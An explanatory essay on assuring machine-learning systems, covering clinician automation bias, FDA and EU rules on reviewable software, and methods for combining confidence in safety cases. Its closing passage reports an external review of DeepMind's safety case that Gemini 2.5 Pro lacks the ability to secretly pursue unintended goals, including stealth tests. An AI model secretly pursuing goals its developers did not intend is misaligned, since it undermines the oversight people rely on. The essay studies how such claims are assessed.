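Information about performance may help doctors more than explanations do. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. The second group scored significantly higher. The trial did not compare this display with an explanation,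 and half the cases contained errors, far more than a useful product would make. Still, a warning about a particular case gives a doctor a reason to check it more closely, which an explanation written to support the advice may not do.

### Higher trust and better decisions

Many studies of explanations measure whether people like them. The 2026 review rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 118 non-experts rated counterfactuals higher than two other methods for understanding, trust and satisfaction. Another surveyed 97 clinicians, who found Grad-CAM maps understandable and trustworthy. These ratings do not show that anyone made a better decision, and for a safety case, higher trust in a wrong output is a hazard.

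Explanations can improve people's accuracy just by making them trust the advice more. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain in accuracy, but the participants saw only correct advice. Anyone who followed the advice more often because of the explanations would have become more accurate, even if their judgement had not improved.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) reports an experiment that separately measured how explanations affect people's responses to correct and wrong advice. With explanations, the share of correct advice that people followed rose from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. If 90% of the advice is right, these figures imply an increase in correct decisions from 66.9% to 70.9%. The paper warns against treating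 this gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

Some evidence, however, suggests that explanations can make people reconsider wrong answers. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, members of the public read radiology reports. In some tasks where both they and the AI had been wrong, seeing the explanation of the AI's wrong prediction led them to the right answer. But a developer has to show that this happens for the intended users and the errors that matter.

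The developer of the retinal software could give graders photographs that the software had wrongly cleared, and show heat maps to half of the graders. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the graders' miss rate from 10% to 5%, the developer would need about 435 independent readings in each group. Software that misses 1% of diseased patients would have to examine about 43,500 diseased patients to produce 435 such photographs. Several graders could read the same photograph, but their readings would then be correlated. Until a developer has such results, the safety case should assume that heat maps do not improve the graders' miss rate.

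### Reasons that patients may be owed

*“Just” accuracy?* agrees with London that much of medicine is opaque. But it argues that accuracy is not enough when hospitals decide who gets scarce care, because procedural fairness requires an explanation. A patient refused an intensive care bed can hardly challenge the decision without knowing the reasons for it.

Similar disputes arise when doctors want to stop treatment they consider futile. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* notes that families often object because nobody has been open about the patient's prospects, or about whether the aim is to spare the patient or to save resources. A black-box model seems poorly suited to discussing these matters openly, although the article also considers whether a more accurate prognosis could make up for this.

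Durán and Jongsma answer a related worry, that opaque systems take choices away from patients. They argue that the threat comes from systems that recommend only one treatment, whether or not anyone can explain them. They propose that the system rank several treatments, and that doctors explain the risks and ask what the patient values. This is a good answer for patients choosing between treatments, but it does little for a patient whom the hospital has refused treatment. Better test results would not settle that patient's complaint, because it is about fairness rather than safety.

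### Reviewability in US and EU law

In the United States, software whose reasoning a clinician can check may need less performance evidence. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains when software for clinicians falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. It must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
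2. It works from medical information, such as patient records and treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a clinician's decision and does not replace or direct the clinician's judgement.
4. It lets the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on the software.

A developer whose software meets all four criteria does not have to show the FDA an accuracy study before selling it. The retinal software fails the first criterion, so it is still a device no matter how well its makers explain it.

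The fourth criterion does not require a readable model. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the results of clinical studies, and a note of anything missing from the patient's data. The clinician should therefore be able to review performance evidence, but the FDA does not check it first.

The guidance also addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, and is stricter about urgent decisions because clinicians have no time to review the suggestions. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from a few familiar measurements may not be regulated as a device, but the same software would be if it predicted an event within 24 hours. The York ventilator model predicts one hour ahead, so it would probably be regulated as a device too. The National Law Review notes that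 many healthcare settings could count as time-critical.

The fourth criterion assumes that clinicians who can review a recommendation will not rely primarily on it, but the experiments give little support for this. CORA gave doctors linked sources, much like those the FDA encourages, and in 15 of 23 cases the doctors abandoned a correct answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one. The FDA says that developers may need usability testing "in some cases", but it would be better to expect a test with deliberately wrong recommendations in every case. A hospital that buys exempt software still needs performance evidence for its own safety case, because the exemption does not make errors rarer.

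The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to provide explanatory information as well as meet the accuracy duty in Article 15. Under Article 13, these systems must be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, they must be designed so that people can oversee them, which includes being able to stay aware of automation bias and override the output. These duties start on the same dates as the accuracy duty.

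Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions. It covers uses on the Act's own list of high-risk systems, such as deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services and triaging emergency patients. Diagnostic devices usually count as high-risk under a different provision, so a patient wrongly cleared by the retinal software would generally have no right to an explanation under this article. A patient given low priority by emergency triage software might have that right, but the hospital could perhaps satisfy it without explaining the model's calculations.

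## Confidence in the safety argument as a whole

The retinal software's safety case is meant to show that the system is acceptably safe for annual screening in these clinics. A measured error rate, a check that the test resembles real use and an audit for shortcuts each support only part of that claim. Whoever approves the software has to decide how much to trust the whole argument, and researchers disagree about whether a number can express that trust.

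### From one test to the top claim

Suppose the software examines 299 diseased patients without a miss, which supports a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. An assessor who started with no opinion can treat that 95% as a probability, but only if the test is valid, meaning that the specialists' diagnoses were right and the patients resembled those the clinics will see. If the assessor is 90% sure of this, the probability that the test is valid and the miss rate is below 1% is

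0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855.

The evidence therefore supports only 85.5% confidence that the software is good. That confidence could be as high as 95.5% if the software were sure to be good even when the test was flawed, but a flawed test gives no reason to think so. A cautious assessor uses the lower figure, an approach similar to conservative Bayesian inference.

Testing more patients would help only slightly. If the software examined 459 diseased patients without a miss, confidence from the test results would rise from 95% to 99%, but multiplying that by the assessor's 90% confidence that the test was valid would give only 89.1%. No number of patients could raise the product above 90%. If a second panel instead confirmed the diagnoses, and the assessor became 97% sure that the test was valid, the original 299 patients would support 92% confidence overall.

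A real safety case has far more than two premises. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried two simple rules on a small part of an argument about AI and cyberattacks: the claim that a company would take its model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. This claim depends on seven judgements, such as whether monitoring would detect the attack within a day. The product rule multiplies the confidence in each judgement and assumes that the judgements are independent. The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives a lower limit that holds however the judgements are related.

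Multiplying illustrative confidence values of 60% to 90% for the seven judgements gave about 17% confidence in the whole argument. The other rule, which subtracts the total doubt from 100%, left no confidence because the doubts added up to more than 100%. To reach 95% by either rule, each of the seven judgements would need about 99.3% confidence. In an argument with 50 judgements, each would need about 99.9%.

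Both rules also penalise thoroughness. A developer who writes down an assumption that a competitor leaves unstated gets a lower confidence figure, even though the argument is no weaker. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed both rules as part of Assurance 2.0, their method for building and checking safety cases, but in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) they no longer recommend either rule for general use. They now choose a formula according to how the sub-claims support the claim above them. The table shows their results for three sub-claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%.

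| How the sub-claims support the claim | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and nobody knows how they are related | Subtract the sum of the doubts from 100% | 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| All must hold, and each is likelier if the earlier ones do (90%, then 89%, then 95%) | Multiply these conditional confidences | 76% |
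| Each covers a separate, equal share of the hazards | Take the average | 85% |
| Each supports the whole claim, but the weaker ones add nothing new | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim for independent reasons | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 100% | 99.7% |

The same three sub-claims can therefore give an overall confidence of anywhere from 55% to 99.7%. An assessor should establish how the sub-claims combine before debating whether to assign 85% or 90% confidence to one of them.

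### When lines of evidence share an assumption

A developer with several weak studies will be tempted to use the last row of the table. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which engineers want to show that a program contains no unreachable code, which should never run but might after a fault. Testing gives 95% confidence, and static analysis, which examines the program without running it, gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% gives 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. They then multiply this by a 90% confidence that the two methods are diverse and independent enough, which gives 89.5%.

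The resulting 89.5% is lower than the 95% for testing alone, so adding evidence seems to have reduced confidence. Whether the result is right depends on what the 90% covers. If the assessor doubts only that the two methods fail independently, the tests are still valid evidence by themselves, and the combined confidence is at least 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or 99%. But the doubt may concern something that both methods need, such as having examined the version of the program that customers will install. If that assumption fails, neither method provides valid evidence. The 89.5% is then correct, and testing alone would have supported only 85.5%.

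Shared assumptions are common in medicine. Suppose the developer of the retinal software has several studies that each give 80% confidence that the software is good enough. The same panel of specialists supplied the diagnoses for all of the studies, and the assessor is 90% sure that those diagnoses are reliable.

| Number of studies | Confidence if the doubts were independent | Confidence if all depend on the same panel |
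|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 88.9% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.9% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 90.0% |

A fourth study with the same panel would raise confidence from 89.9% by about a tenth of a percentage point. If it instead took its diagnoses from three-dimensional retinal scans, and was just as convincing on its own, confidence would rise to about 98%. The developer should therefore look for a study that could succeed even if the panel was wrong.

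### Searching for defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, reasons to doubt the support for it. For example, finding that the software had missed 10 of a clinic's last 50 diseased patients would rebut the claim that the software misses fewer than 1%. Finding that the test photographs came from a better camera than the clinics use would undercut the claim without showing that the software is bad.

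The search for defeaters is central to Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby introduced in a manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020). In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they require a justification to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Developers first build the positive argument, in which each step must follow logically from the ones below it. They then look for defeaters, and finally assess the doubts they could not resolve.

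While a defeater is unresolved, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the top-level claim. An open question about the specialists' diagnoses would therefore block approval of the retinal software even if a calculation gave 99% confidence. If the defeater is right, the developer has to change the system or the argument.

Some doubts will always remain, such as the chance that a system that can tolerate two faults will have three. Bloomfield and Rushby ask developers to estimate how likely such an event is and how much harm it would do, and to record that they have accepted the risk. Small doubts also add up, so ten minor warnings from a code-checking program may be acceptable even if a hundred would not be.

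Barrett and colleagues offer a checklist of possible defeaters. One is a key term that changes meaning between the top of the argument and the bottom. In the retinal case, "disease" might mean sight-threatening disease in the top claim but any diabetic eye disease in the test. The software could then detect 95% of all cases but a smaller share of the sight-threatening ones. They also suggest starting with the defeaters that are most likely to be right, easiest to investigate and most disruptive if confirmed, so that the team doesn't spend time refining an argument it will have to abandon.

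Barrett and colleagues want people from outside the company to help search for defeaters, because developers tend to look for evidence that they are right. Outside help matters because it is hard to tell whether no credible defeaters remain or nobody has thought of another one. Nobody can measure how many a search has missed, and a careless team will run out of ideas sooner than a careful one.

### Weighing a piece of evidence

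Assurance 2.0 also requires each piece of evidence to be strong enough before an assessor can use it in the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby judge this strength by comparing how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false, using the same likelihood ratio that Kaur applied to red-teaming. A high probability that the claim is true, given the evidence, is not enough, because the assessor may have been almost as sure before seeing the evidence.

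Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the idea with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain fact and the arrows show which facts depend on which others. When someone fixes the value of one node, a computer program updates the probabilities of the rest. In the example, the result of a software test depends on whether the software is correct and whether the test oracle, which decides which outputs count as right, is correct. Both the software and the oracle depend on the written specification. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that their probabilities were "plucked from the air".

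In this network, correct software passes the tests 98.5% of the time and incorrect software passes 33% of the time. Passing raises the probability that the software is correct from 98.5% to 99.5%, so most of the final confidence comes from the starting probabilities rather than the tests. With the same pass rates, an assessor who started at 50% would reach only 75%.

The network also helps to find the cause, which is partly a poor oracle. If the engineers first check that the specification is testable, and go ahead only if it is, incorrect software passes 13% of the time. The assessor who began at 50% would then reach 88%. For the retinal software, the oracle is the panel of specialists, so the developer could get stronger evidence from the same patients by first checking the panel against a better examination of the eye.

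Networks can represent a shared cause, such as a bad specification that causes errors in both the software and the oracle, but they take skill to build and are hard to check. For example, the probabilities that Bloomfield and Rushby list give a pass rate of about 14% for incorrect software, not 33%, and few readers would notice this without redoing the calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend networks only for the parts of an argument where the dependencies are complicated.

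### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A single probability cannot distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence that points both ways. Someone who has never seen a detector work might give it a 50% chance of spotting the next object, and so might someone who has watched it succeed 1,000 times and fail 1,000 times. Subjective logic keeps these cases apart by dividing an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* observations in favour and *s* against, the usual formulas are

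belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

The person with no evidence has an uncertainty of 1, while the other has an uncertainty of 0.001 and an almost equal split between belief and disbelief.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, apply this to a neural network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, it detected 2,334 cones and missed 106. The formulas give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. This uncertainty reflects only the number of cones, so the method adds uncertainty about the quality of the data set. One way is to scale down belief and disbelief. An assessor who gave the data set 80% trust would get a belief of 0.765, a disbelief of 0.035 and an uncertainty of 0.201, almost all of which would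 remain even with ten times as many cones from the same source.

The opinion then changes as the car drives. In a simulation, a monitor examined ten frames at a time and counted a violation whenever the detector missed at least half of the nearby cones in a frame. Frames without violations slowly raised belief in the claim, while a violation immediately lowered it by more than an ordinary Bayesian update would. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues chose this rule so that operators would react quickly. The belief value is therefore better suited to triggering an alarm than to estimating how likely the claim is to be true.

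The starting opinion is also a problem, because its belief of 0.956 is essentially the share of cones detected, while the safety case needs confidence in a claim, such as that the detector finds enough cones. The test would make it more than 99.9% likely that the detector meets a requirement of 94%, but only about 18% likely that it meets one of 96%. The formulas give a belief of 0.956 in both cases because they do not use the requirement. A developer who uses subjective logic therefore has to calculate the probability of meeting the requirement separately before putting an opinion into the argument.

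### Implausible results and the replies to them

In a report for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve proposed methods for calculating confidence. They altered the examples that the methods' inventors had published and found that the results were sometimes implausible. In one example, a system was safe if engineers had dealt with every hazard on a list. Reducing confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

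Other methods can hide a serious weakness among many strengths. If an argument has 20 equally weighted sub-claims, 19 with 95% confidence and one with none, the average is still about 90%. Results can also depend on how the developer divides the argument. Two sub-claims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%, but if the developer splits the first into ten and gives each 95%, the average becomes 90.9%.

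Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 applies numbers only after people have judged the argument to be logically sound and resolved its defeaters, so a sub-claim with no support would stop the process before any calculation. Even if the calculation went ahead, their method would give about 0.009% in the first example, because it multiplies by confidence in the hazard list. They consider the third example contrived, because each part of a divided test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole.

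These replies deal with the most absurd results, but they leave a good deal to human judgement. Someone has to decide whether a sub-claim with 70% confidence is sound enough to proceed, and if it is, an average can still hide its lower confidence. The replies also do not answer the more basic complaint in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* that inventors usually illustrate their methods with examples instead of testing them in controlled experiments or on historical cases. Recalculating the examples shows that a method is consistent, but not that systems with a calculated confidence of 95% are safe more often than systems with 80%.

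Practitioners are sceptical of numerical methods too. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed these methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. That person had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

Both verbal and numerical estimates can mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials interpreted a "fair chance" of success in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion, and that before the Challenger disaster managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather. Confidence calculations are probably safest when used to compare arguments or decide what to work on next. In the cyberattack example, refuting a doubt about detection would raise overall confidence from 17% to 25%, while refuting a doubt about the emergency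 shutdown would raise it only to 20%. The team can reasonably start with detection even if it doesn't believe any of these percentages.

### Two assessments of real systems

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, conclude that a safety case for machine learning needs both qualitative argument and quantitative evidence, and that developers have to keep refining it after release. They point out that numerical methods need reliable confidence values as inputs, but that these values are themselves uncertain and subjective. One alternative they describe is a separate confidence argument, which explains why people should believe the stated context, the evidence and the reasoning connecting them, and records the remaining doubts. For the retinal software, it might cover whether the clinics use the approved camera, whether the panel was competent,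 and whether a low miss rate is enough to make the service safe.

The assurance case for the Moorfields retinal system is an early example of what a written argument can add to good accuracy figures. Besides the limits already described, such as data from a single hospital, Picardi and Habli record the professions and experience of the eight human experts compared with the system. Four were retina specialists with 12 to 21 years of experience, and four were optometrists with 3 to 15. The two experts who matched the system from scans alone were both retina specialists, so the six it outperformed included all four optometrists. A reviewer who knows this may be less impressed by the comparison, or may ask how the system compares with specialists only.

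Picardi and Habli also acknowledge that their case does not directly address patient safety. They argue that the system performs as well as experts, but do not trace how a wrong referral could injure someone. They raise human and organisational factors that are hard to quantify, and question whether regulators have the skills to challenge evidence about machine learning. None of these gaps would appear in an accuracy figure, and a formula for combining confidence would include them only if someone had first written them into the argument.

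In 2026, a team of six reviewed Google DeepMind's published safety case for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The safety case argues that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The team, which included Bloomfield, used Assurance 2.0. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, report that two members tried to weigh the evidence by asking how much more likely each result was if the claim was true. They found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but its outputs were "not directly useful". This verdict is more persuasive than the same one from a critic, because one of the method's inventors was on the team.

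In their main findings, the reviewers used five verbal grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, instead of point estimates. The probabilities they needed were highly subjective, and the pieces of evidence overlapped. More precise arithmetic also could not settle the main disagreements, which were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to real use. The stealth tests gave moderate confirmation that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak confirmation that it lacked this ability in deployment.
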